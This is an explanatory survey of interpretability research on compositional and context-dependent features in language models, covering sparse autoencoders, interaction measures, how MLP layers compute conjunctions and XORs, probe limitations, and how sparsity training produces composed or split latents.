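# Compositional and context-dependent features in language models

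## Features, directions and what it means to exist only in combination

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. In the most common working description of language models, the network's internal state at any moment holds some features, which are properties of the text such as "this is French" or "the subject is plural". Each feature has its own direction in the space of possible states, and the state is the sum of the directions for the features present. Two kinds of feature fit this description badly: compositional features, which arise only when other features occur together, and context-dependent features, whose direction or meaning shifts with the surrounding text. How much of a model's working the description leaves out is an open question, and it is easily confused because "exists only in combination"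 can mean several different things.

### From tokens to directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long vector of numbers. It then keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard account, in which each layer reads the stream and adds its output back, so a later layer receives the sum of everything the earlier layers added. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation.

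Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers carry information between positions. For each token, they compute weights over the earlier tokens and copy in a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. MLP layers work on one position at a time, passing its vector through many neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum and then applies a nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives the step as h = u + MLP(u), where u is the input vector and h is the output vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

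The linear representation hypothesis concerns what these vectors hold. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write an activation as

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where v_i is a vector of length one for feature i and a_i is the strength of that feature. The number of features can exceed the number of dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. It works as long as few features are active at once and their directions are nearly at right angles, because the inner product of x with v_i then comes out close to a_i. If two directions have an inner product of 0.05, an active neighbour of strength 1 puts an error of only 0.05 into the reading.

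The direction that best detects a feature may differ from the direction along which the model wrote it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation (writing a feature along a direction) from linear accessibility (reading it back), using the features "cat" and "happy" as an example. Their vectors are not at right angles, but a readout vector for "cat" that is at right angles to the "happy" vector recovers "cat" perfectly.

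### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

The hypothesis leaves open which directions a given model uses. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, lightly adapted, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

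The left-hand equation is the encoder, which multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies a function σ that sets most entries to zero. The few nonzero entries make up the sparse code z. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions d_i plus a constant. Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, and the researcher chooses how many there are. Leask and colleagues used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

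Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ while keeping the number of active latents low. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this either by adding a penalty proportional to the total size of z or by keeping only the K largest entries and setting the rest to zero. The paper uses "feature" for what the dictionary learned, which is a common source of confusion. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) reserves "feature" for a property the model itself works with and uses "latent" for a learned SAE direction, which may or may not match a feature.

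The additive picture comes from the decoder. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) points out that an active latent i contributes z_i d_i to the reconstruction regardless of context. The amount z_i can vary, but the direction d_i stays the same whatever else is active.

If latents matched features and features simply added up, adding adjectives to a noun should activate more latents without switching any off, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 chains of phrases, each adding as many as five adjectives to a noun, and compared the latents active on the noun's own tokens. Typically 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents switched off, and the loss grew with more adjectives. (An SAE that allows exactly K active latents must fail this test, because each newly active latent displaces another, but the result also held for SAEs without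 that limit.) Sufficiently wide SAEs passed a similar test on synthetic activations, which the team made by adding known directions, so the failure has something to do with real activations. The number of lost latents doesn't show whether the model changed its representation of the shovel or the SAE used different latents to describe a nearly unchanged representation.

### Measuring "more than the sum"

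Take two features that can each be absent (0) or present (1), and let f(a, b) be some quantity measured in each of the four states. Their interaction is

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

Regrouped, I is the effect of adding the first feature when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. If the two effects are equal, I is zero and the features are additive. Medical statisticians use the same contrast to ask whether two treatments reinforce each other. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) gives it as (1) + ab − a − b, where ab is the outcome with both treatments and (1) the outcome with neither. It also warns that estimates of interactions can be less precise than estimates of separate effects. This is expected, since an interaction combines four noisy measurements instead of two.

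In a made-up activation with three dimensions, "blue" adds 2 to the first number and "square" adds 3 to the second.

| Features present | Additive activation | Activation with an extra part | Neuron reading the additive activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Blue | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Square | (1, 4, 0) | (1, 4, 0) | 0 |
| Both | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 2) | 2 |
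| Interaction | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 2 |

In the additive column, the four terms cancel. In the next column, the activation has a component along the third dimension only when both features are present, so adding their separate effects can't account for it. The last column shows a neuron later in the model that adds the first two numbers of the additive activation, subtracts 5, and replaces negative results with zero. Its output has an interaction of 2, although its input has none.

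The same pair of features can be additive in one place and not in another, and the choice of output scale matters just as much. Suppose only two answers are possible, and the logit of the right one leads by 0 with neither feature, 2 with either alone, and 4 with both. The logits are additive, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, which gives an interaction of −0.28, as if the features interfered with each other. If the lead starts at −4 instead, the four values are −4, −2, −2 and 0, and the interaction in probability is +0.28, as if the features reinforced each other. Each feature adds 2 to the lead in both examples, but the probability curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, and the two examples fall on different parts of it.

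Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, extend the contrast to larger sets of latents and average it over which other latents are present. They prove that all interactions vanish if, over the activations tested, the measured behaviour is a weighted sum of the activation's components plus a constant. In all three of their main models, interactions were smaller for simple copying than for recalling facts.

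Whether features interact also depends on which features count as basic. For example, suppose two tiles are each either blue or red, and an output is 1 when the colours match and 0 otherwise. The output has an interaction of 2 if the basic features are "left is blue" and "right is blue", but none if they are "left is blue" and "the tiles match". Ma and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a real model by mixing the contributions of the active latents into new coordinates, while keeping their total and the space they span unchanged. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the effects of single latents left about 2% of the variation in behaviour unexplained, compared with about 12% for the mixed coordinates.

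SAE latents therefore look like a better basis than an arbitrary one, but researchers disagree about whether there is a single correct basis. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so a unit in one dictionary can be a compound in another. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue for a unique set of atoms. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need an awkward construction to mention a tree alone. Their theorem makes this intuition precise. Suppose activations are sums of at most K features, every set of K features occurs, and the features' strengths vary freely. Then any exact dictionary must sometimes use at least K entries at once,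 and one with fewer entries in total than there are features must sometimes use at least 2K. In support, they report that about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 latents. They tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the result may not hold for the residual stream of a model that writes text.

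### Three ways to exist only in combination

Suppose an SAE has a latent that fires only for blue squares. Leask and colleagues use this example for combinations that the dictionary invents. A model represents three colours and three shapes, and for a coloured shape it adds one vector of each kind. Six latents describe this completely. Nine latents, one per coloured shape, also do, with one active latent per object instead of two, and the pressure for sparsity favours that saving. The model has done nothing but add, and its activations show no interaction. (The uniqueness theorem does not forbid the nine-latent dictionary, because in this toy world no object has two colours and no colour comes in degrees.)

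Koromilas and colleagues use "Starbucks" as an example of a combination that has its own representation in the model. A text can mention a star and a coffee without having anything to do with the brand, so a model that builds the brand from those two features has to add a component that neither supplies, like the 2 in the third dimension of the table. An ordinary SAE can then use a dedicated latent for Starbucks, which hides the link to the parts, or the "star" and "coffee" latents, which do not distinguish the brand from a chance co-occurrence. Measurement is needed to establish whether any particular model builds Starbucks this way. A dedicated latent is not proof, because the blue-square latent is also one direction that fires for one combination. To distinguish the two cases, one has to subtract the parts from the representation and check whether anything is left.

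Some combinations are not contained in any single activation. Wattenberg and Viégas observe that a plain sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector is the same whichever animal is sitting on the other. One way for a model to keep the difference is to spread it over two token positions, so that anyone reading the activations has to compare the two. Attention layers routinely make such comparisons. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. At a closing bracket, the second layer put about 98% or more of its attention on the correct opener. Blocking that one connection reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points on the harder test sets, compared with about 1 point for blocking a random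 connection. Because the pairing exists as a match between two positions, a dictionary that rebuilds one position at a time has no entry for it, whatever the dictionary's size. The information retrieved through the match does become an ordinary part of an activation once attention has copied it into the residual stream.

### Decodable, stored, used

Claims that a model "has" a combination conflate whether an observer can decode it from the activations, whether the model learned to store it, and whether the model uses it.

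The usual tool for decoding is a linear probe, a simple classifier that draws one flat boundary through the space of activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well just by memorising words, which is why researchers also train control probes on random labels. A probe can also detect a combination that the model doesn't represent. In the additive column of the table, the first two numbers sum to 2, 4, 5 and 7, so a probe with its threshold at 6 detects "blue and square" perfectly even though the model has no separate representation of blue squares. No single threshold on a weighted sum can pick out "blue or square but not both" from an additive activation, so a probe that succeeds on it is evidence of something nonadditive, but doesn't show what that something is.

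"Deliberately" is shorthand here, since models do not plan their own storage. It means that training gave the combination a direction because having one improves predictions, not as a side effect of other computations. This is the hardest of the three questions to settle. One check is to repeat the probe on a copy of the network with shuffled weights. If the combination can still be decoded there, learning had little to do with it. If it can't, the direction may still be a by-product of something useful that the trained network does.

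To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers can find its direction with a probe, remove it, and see whether behaviour changes. Often it barely does. In the bracket models, a probe could read nesting depth from the activations with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder variants, yet removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Sharma and colleagues did find signs that attention uses depth when choosing where to look, so it is safer to call the directions "unnecessary" than "unused". *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for a probe that detects true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing latents that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random latents. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse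 in image models that count objects, where swapping some middle-layer activations changed the answer although probes recovered little of the count from them.

Even a successful intervention on a combination can mislead. Subtracting the blue-square latent's direction from the additive activation (3, 4, 0) removes (2, 3, 0) and leaves (1, 1, 0), the state with neither feature. Any behaviour that depended on blue alone or square alone also changes, so the model appears to have been using blue squares even if it wasn't. A fair test removes only what the interaction contrast isolates, which is (0, 0, 2) in the column with the extra part. Removing this leaves blue and square unchanged.

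## How MLP layers compute conjunctions of features

A conjunction is a feature that is present only when two other features are both present, such as "the first name is Michael and the surname is Jordan". One neuron is enough to compute it. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Then

$$\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1) = a \wedge b$$

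where ∧ means "and". The sum a + b exceeds 1 only when both features are present, so the neuron outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other three.

10,000 features form 49,995,000 pairs (10,000 × 9,999 / 2), far too many for each to have its own neuron in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072. Most pairs are surely useless for predicting text, but if even one in a thousand is worth computing, that makes about 50,000 conjunctions. A layer that computes this many has to share its neurons among them. Researchers call this computation in superposition, extending the term superposition, which refers to storing more features than there are dimensions.

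### Sharing neurons between pairs

An MLP layer can compute the conjunction of every pair of features at once. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) calls this task universal AND. In its construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features. The neuron counts how many are present, subtracts 1, and applies ReLU, so it fires when at least two are present. Its output alone isn't enough to tell which ones. To read off "A and B", one averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both A and B.

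A hypothetical example shows why averaging works. Suppose there are 10,000 features and 10,000 neurons, each feature has a 10% chance of joining each neuron's subset, and the input contains only features A, B and C. Any one feature then belongs to about 1,000 subsets, any pair shares about 100, and any three share about 10.

| Pair | Outputs of the 100 or so neurons that read both | Average |
|---|---|---|
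| A and B (both present) | 1, or 2 if the subset also contains C | 1.1 |
| A and D (only A present) | 0, plus 1 for each of B and C in the subset | 0.2 |
| D and E (neither present) | 0, unless the subset contains at least two of A, B and C | 0.03 |

The method needs sparse inputs because features outside the pair cause errors. If 100 features were present instead of 3, about 10 of them would fall into each neuron's subset, and the reading for "A and D" would be 9.9 instead of 0.2. Smaller subsets reduce the error but leave each pair with fewer shared neurons to average over, which a wider layer can offset. With a million neurons and a 1% chance of each feature joining a given neuron's subset, a pair still shares about 100 neurons, and the false reading for "A and D" with 3 features present falls to 0.02.

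Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of features present and a fixed error ε, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m, where m is the number of features. Their proof uses a width proportional to log⁸ m / ε². This result describes growth, and little about any particular model follows from it. For m = 10,000, log⁸ m is about 52 million (with natural logarithms), which is already more than one neuron per pair. The logarithms guarantee that no pair gets an unlucky draw of neurons. The example above uses far fewer neurons but lacks this guarantee.

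### Two meanings of "linearly represented"

Most probing work uses a weak sense of the term, in which an activation represents a feature if some read-off vector r gives every input with the feature a higher score than every input without it. Hänni and colleagues need something stricter, which they call ε-linear representation. For every input, the reading itself must be close to the right value:

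$$|\,r \cdot x - f\,| < \varepsilon$$

Here x is the activation, f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and r may include a constant.

The two senses differ for an activation that only adds two features. Such an activation represents every conjunction weakly, but always with an error of at least 1/4 in at least one state. Any weighted sum of a and b has an interaction of zero, as measured by the four-term contrast from the previous section, while a ∧ b has an interaction of 1. The errors in the four states must account for this difference of 1, so at least one of them has a magnitude of 1/4 or more. The reading (a + b)/2 − 1/4 achieves this limit, with values of −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4.

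Later layers can build on features with a clear gap between "present" and "absent", but may be unable to build on features without one. Take two numbers between −1 and 1, and call each feature present if its number is positive. A positive and a negative number can be arbitrarily close together, but the output of any given MLP layer can change only so steeply with its input. No MLP layer can therefore give a reading close to 1 for every positive number and close to 0 for every negative one. Hänni and colleagues also state that no MLP layer can make the conjunction of the two features even weakly readable in this example. That appears to be a mistake, because three neurons can compute the smaller of the two numbers, as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is positive exactly when both features are present. The example does rule out an ε-linear reading.

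### Random weights are enough

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents all pairwise conjunctions in the strict sense, so the subsets are not necessary. The reason is easiest to see if every weight is either +1 or −1 and only features a and b are present. Each neuron is then one of four kinds, depending on the signs of its weights for a and b.

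| Weights on a and b | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same-sign rows minus opposite-sign rows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of opposite-sign rows | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the fifth row is a ∧ b. The proof uses the same read-off with normally distributed weights, adding the outputs of neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracting the rest. Other features that are present add noise to each neuron, but the noise averages out as the number of neurons d grows, leaving an error of about 1/√d. The last row is "a or b but not both", or exclusive or (XOR).

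This holds even if the input features are in superposition and their number is any fixed power of d, as long as only a few are present at once. An untrained layer can therefore have a readable direction for each of millions of conjunctions that serve no purpose.

### How many neurons it takes

The paper's abstract gives a width of about m^(2/3) for a single layer, which doesn't match the theorems. Ignoring powers of log m, the theorems give these widths:

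| Task | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|
| All pairs, one layer, each feature on its own input | 1/ε² |
| All pairs, one layer, inputs in superposition (Theorem 2) | √m / ε² |
| A circuit of many layers with up to m gates in each (Theorem 8) | m^(2/3) s² |

Here s is the largest number of features present at once. The exponent 2/3 belongs to the deep circuits, where small errors would otherwise grow from layer to layer. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues insert error-correction layers, which read each feature, write it into a random set of neurons, and round each neuron to the nearest whole number. Rounding removes errors only if they are small to begin with, and this limits m to about d^(3/2), or equivalently requires d to be at least about m^(2/3). (As weak evidence that real models correct errors, they cite tests in which small changes to GPT-2 Small's activations barely altered its output.)

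The abstract may still be partly right. The appendix gives an estimate of about √m / d^(3/4) for the noise in each neuron of a correction layer. Each neuron in the construction from the sketch of Theorem 2 also sums many imprecise readings, so the same estimate seems to apply, and that construction may need m^(2/3) neurons after all. The random layer does not need that many, so a width of √m still looks attainable.

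In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) counted possible tasks to find a lower bound on the number of neurons a network needs. Suppose a network has to output 10,000 specified pairs, in a specified order, out of the 49,995,000 possible pairs. There are roughly 49,995,000 to the power of 10,000 such lists, and each needs different parameters, so the parameters must hold at least 256,000 bits. At one bit per weight, a square weight matrix that holds this many bits needs at least 506 neurons. In general, computing m′ conjunctions takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n conjunctions. Storing features without computing them takes far fewer neurons, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n.

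Universal AND doesn't break this limit, even though it produces about m²/2 conjunctions with very few neurons, because it is a single fixed task. The choice of pairs lies entirely in the read-off vectors, which the neuron count excludes. A layer that has to deliver particular conjunctions to the next layer must select them itself. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), makes the same distinction between representing outputs and computing the ones a task requires.

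For requested conjunctions, Adler and Shavit's construction needs about √m′ log m′ neurons, which is close to the minimum and well below the m^(2/3) of the deep circuits. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the lower count to applying a threshold after every stage. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that keeping the expected number of errors near zero can take more dimensions than making every output correct with high probability. The two criteria differ because gates that read the same features tend to fail together. For example, a layer that makes ten million errors on one input in a million and none on the rest still averages ten errors per input.

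### What training finds

None of this shows that training produces such circuits. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, tested whether it does by training 1,000 neurons to compute the conjunctions of all 4,950 pairs of 100 features, with three features present at a time. A linear readout layer, trained along with the neurons, stood in for the rest of a model. The inputs were not in superposition, so the only limitation was having fewer neurons than pairs.

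The network learned universal AND, but every neuron read every feature, whereas each neuron in Hänni and colleagues' first construction reads only a small subset. Each neuron's weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. To compute the AND of two features, the readout added the neurons whose weights for those features matched and subtracted the others, as in the table for random weights. Even with one neuron available for each pair, training spread every conjunction over all the neurons. Newgas estimates that this dense circuit outperforms the sparse one when few features are present, because reading more features makes each neuron noisier but gives each conjunction many more neurons to average over. The estimate relies on approximations that Newgas did not prove.

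Newgas found a similar pattern after freezing the first layer at random values and training only the readout. The two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor, so much of what training had to learn was how to read conjunctions that random weights already provide. The circuit broke down when ten or more features were present and there were few neurons. In some runs the output for a pair became roughly 0.4(a + b), which is additive and so computes no conjunction.

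Other training setups produce different circuits. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. The loss was the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily than the usual square. With this loss, the network used a small set of neurons specific to each feature and appeared to compute all 100 functions. Adler and Shavit report that later work also found one of their sparse techniques in small trained networks. Training can evidently produce circuits that share neurons across features, but these results all come from toy networks, and they differ on whether the circuits are sparse or dense.

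### Reading XOR from a language model

Once a conjunction is readable, XOR is too, because

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2\,(a \wedge b)$$

where ⊕ stands for XOR. With both features present, the right-hand side is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The residual stream carries a and b past the MLP layer, so a later readout can combine them with the conjunction. If each of the three readings has an error of at most ε, the XOR has an error of at most 4ε. Before the MLP layer, an additive activation gives no usable reading at all. XOR has an interaction of −2, so by the earlier argument the error is at least 1/2, no better than always answering one half.

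Hänni and colleagues suggest that random conjunctions could explain a 2024 result by the interpretability researcher Sam Marks. Marks found that linear probes could recover XORs of seemingly unrelated features from language models. He took 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their 1,500 negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The features were whether the statement began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 14 of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, trained probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

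The probes classified XORs perfectly or almost perfectly in every case Marks tried, including "Alice" XOR "not", which has no obvious use. They did as well on random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The baseline is 75%, because a probe can get that score on XOR by detecting "a or b", which is wrong only when both are present. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" but scored no higher than 75% on their XOR.

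It is unclear how far this extends beyond simple properties of words. Another researcher tested a different model on "Alice" XOR positive sentiment in product reviews. In early results, probes scored above 90% on each feature alone, but at most 75% on the XOR. There is also a mathematical limit. If N features can occur in every combination, linear probes can separate all their possible XORs only if the activation has at least 2^(N/2) dimensions, so LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions are enough for at most 24 features.

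### Useful or incidental?

One explanation for Marks's result is that the model computes many of these XORs because they are useful. "Not" reverses the truth of a statement, so a model may need to combine "not" with other features by XOR. Early layers might also compute many combinations before the model has determined which ones are relevant to the text. This explanation is less plausible for "true" XOR "banana", unless the model has learned to combine features in general.

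Alternatively, the XORs may be by-products. The random-weights theorem makes this plausible, but on its own it predicts XORs in the shuffled model too. The theorem assumes sparse inputs and a strong enough signal from each feature, which shuffled weights may not provide. In a separate test on synthetic data, every feature was always either +1 or −1, so the inputs weren't sparse. There, random MLP layers made XOR readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. A trained model may provide this redundancy.

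XORs could also be a side effect of useful computation. If attention heads that carry one feature also carry another, the two compete for attention, and the first feature's representation shifts slightly whenever the second is present. A probe can detect the XOR from this shift if it is consistent. Marks leaned towards a related explanation, in which a probe combines weak signals from many useful features that happen to correlate with the conjunction.

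"Not" and "Alice" lined up with the first and third directions of greatest variation in Marks's activations, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. The XOR's weakness doesn't settle whether it is a by-product or a feature the model uses, because features used only occasionally should also be weak.

### Why probes still generalise

If models represent XORs of arbitrary pairs of features, probes should often fail on new kinds of data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature a using only texts in which b is absent. In those texts a and a ⊕ b are identical, so the probe can't learn to distinguish them. If their directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the probe gives them equal weight. When b is present, a ⊕ b is the opposite of a, so the two contributions cancel and accuracy falls to 50%. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, and b can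 be any feature the researcher forgot to vary.

Probes usually do better than this, probably because the directions differ in strength. A probe that separates the training examples by the widest margin weights each direction in proportion to its strength. If a is twice as strong as a ⊕ b, the two contribute 4 + 1 = 5 to the score during training and 4 − 1 = 3 when b is present, so the probe still gives the right answer but with a smaller margin for noise.

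The readout weights in Newgas's circuit support the same conclusion. The largest is about 13.3 for XOR and 4 for a single feature, so a probe with the usual penalty on squared weights will favour the single feature, though a penalty on absolute weights can reverse this preference under some settings. In Marks's experiments, a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements, but probes trained on plain statements transferred less well to negated ones. Anyone relying on a probe therefore needs to test it on texts whose background features differ from those in the training data.

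### What a readable combination is evidence for

A probe can detect "blue and square" in a purely additive activation, so high accuracy on a conjunction is almost no evidence by itself that a nonlinear step has combined the two features, or something closely correlated with them. It would be better evidence if the probe's output were less than 1/4 from the correct value in all four states, or if an XOR probe clearly beat 75% accuracy when the four states are equally common.

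Even if a combination of features can be read from an MLP layer's output, training may not have selected it, and later layers may not use it. Hänni and colleagues similarly warn that a model may not use every feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Shuffling the weights is an imperfect control because it also destroys the strong, redundant features that may make by-products readable. Comparing pairs within the same trained layer avoids that problem. If "Michael and Jordan" has a much stronger conjunction component than "Michael and Tuesday", and "Jordan" and "Tuesday" are about equally strong on their own, generic mixing is a poor explanation for the difference.

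## How sparsity training turns combinations into single latents

Even if a model only adds two features, an SAE trained on its activations may learn a separate latent for their combination. In the earlier blue-square example, six latents for separate colours and shapes are enough, but with nine latents for coloured shapes, only one has to fire at a time instead of two. "Blue square" is then a composed latent, meaning one that fires for a combination that separate latents could describe.

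SAE training trades reconstruction error against sparsity. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the error is directly linked to the model's behaviour. Both dictionaries reconstruct coloured shapes perfectly, so the sparsity penalty determines which one training favours.

### What the penalty rewards

The penalty usually depends on either L0, the number of active latents, or L1, the sum of their activations. L1 is easier to minimise by gradient descent because it changes smoothly, while L0 changes in jumps. However, an SAE could lower L1 without changing its reconstruction by lengthening its decoder directions and shrinking the activations to match. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) uses a common solution, fixing the length of every decoder direction at one.

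Suppose the directions for blue and square also have length one and are at right angles, and an object has both features at strength 1. Two separate latents, one for each feature, each fire at 1, so L0 is 2 and L1 is 2. The sum of the two directions has length √2, by Pythagoras. A single latent that points along this sum therefore fires at √2, so L0 is 1 and L1 is about 1.41.

The SAE's encoder can detect the combination without help from the model. If b and s are 1 when blue and square are present and 0 when they aren't, the encoder can compute

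$$\text{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,(b + s - 1)\big)$$

which is √2 for a blue square and 0 for any other object. This is the one-neuron conjunction from the previous section, except that the neuron belongs to the SAE.

In general, k attributes with n values each need kn separate latents or n^k fully composed ones. Composing them all reduces L0 from k to 1 and L1 from k to √k. The number n^k soon exceeds any realistic dictionary, but this doesn't rule out composition, because a dictionary can combine attributes in smaller groups. For six attributes with ten values each, the options include:

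| Each latent stands for | Latents needed | L0 per object | L1 per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 60 | 6 | 6.00 |
| A pair of values | 300 | 3 | 4.24 |
| A triple of values | 2,000 | 2 | 3.46 |
| All six values | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.45 |

A real dictionary also has to represent thousands of other features, so a composed latent takes a place that one of them could have used. Suppose the loss is the squared error plus 0.1 times L1. A composed latent for a common pair lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.059 each time the pair occurs. Giving up the latent for a rarer feature raises it by about 0.9 each time that feature occurs, because the squared error rises by 1 and the L1 penalty falls by 0.1. If the pair is more than about 15 times as common as the rare feature, the loss is lower when the dictionary has a latent for the pair and none for the rare feature.

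Composition is less effective when feature strengths vary. If blue has strength 1 and square has strength 0.5, a diagonal latent's best reconstruction is 0.75 of each, with a squared error of 0.125. The dictionary then needs more latents for other ratios, or small corrections from the separate latents. This is why the uniqueness theorem described earlier requires strengths to vary freely. SAEs also don't always learn composed latents when they have room for them. In the adjective test by Bolik and colleagues, sufficiently wide SAEs kept a noun's latents active on synthetic activations, although composed latents would have been sparser.

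### Composed latents in toy models

Researchers have looked for composed latents in toy models, where they choose the features. In one experiment, each input contained one of two x-features and one of two y-features, with random strengths between 0 and 1. A tiny network stored all four features in two dimensions, and the researchers trained SAEs on its activations. At nearly every setting, the SAEs learned latents pointing halfway between an x-feature and a y-feature.

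One objection is that the data don't show that the experimenters' features are "real" and the diagonals are "combinations". The network had stored the two x-features as opposite directions, and likewise the two y-features, so the activations evenly filled a square. An SAE is trained only on these activations, and four diagonal latents describe every point in the square as well as latents along the horizontal and vertical axes do. One commenter therefore considered the result a success for SAEs. The experimenters largely accepted the criticism and concluded that they needed a better dataset.

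L1 is slightly lower on average when the latents follow the diagonals. For a point with strengths x and y, L1 is x + y if the latents follow the axes, which averages 1. If they follow the diagonals, it is √2 times the larger strength, which averages 0.94. Nearly every point needs two latents in both cases, though, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the blue-square case, where one latent replaces two.

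In a variant, three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. By the same arithmetic, the axes then have a lower loss (0.63 against 0.77) if the network stores the features in the same way. More SAEs found the original features, but not reliably. The others probably missed them because training failed to minimise the loss, rather than because the loss favoured the wrong solution.

### Feature splitting

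Some of a larger dictionary's extra capacity goes to composed latents, and some to feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace one broad latent. In a well-known case, a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

A larger dictionary can split a feature into several latents even when there are no finer features to find, so splitting alone doesn't show that the model uses finer features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues, who used data made of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, which has two features by construction. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for every penalty weight tested up to about 7. They also found that a single two-valued property,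 the order of two names in a sentence, was split across at least ten latents in a GPT-2 Small dictionary. Most of these latents fired on small, separate sets of prompts with no obvious meaning.

Dorrell shows that splitting has no natural stopping point under an L1 penalty. Whenever two latents with different directions fire for one activation, a single latent pointing at that activation could reconstruct it equally well with a smaller L1 penalty, just as the diagonal of a rectangle is shorter than two adjacent sides combined. With unlimited latents, the loss is lowest when the dictionary is little more than a list of the training data, where each activation has its own latent or shares one with activations that lie in the same direction from the decoder's constant vector.

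These results assume an ideal encoder, and real SAEs are far from the unlimited case. Still, they imply that a larger dictionary isn't automatically closer to the model's own features. (Features that need several dimensions, the subject of the next section, can also cause splitting.)

### Comparing dictionaries by stitching

A larger dictionary might contain new information, or it might just describe differently what a smaller dictionary already covers. To find out which, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error.

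Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger SAE's latents by their cosine similarity to those in the smaller SAE. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. In GPT-2 Small, latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 mostly reduced the error when added to it. Leask and colleagues call these novel latents. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768 reduced the squared error by almost 10%.

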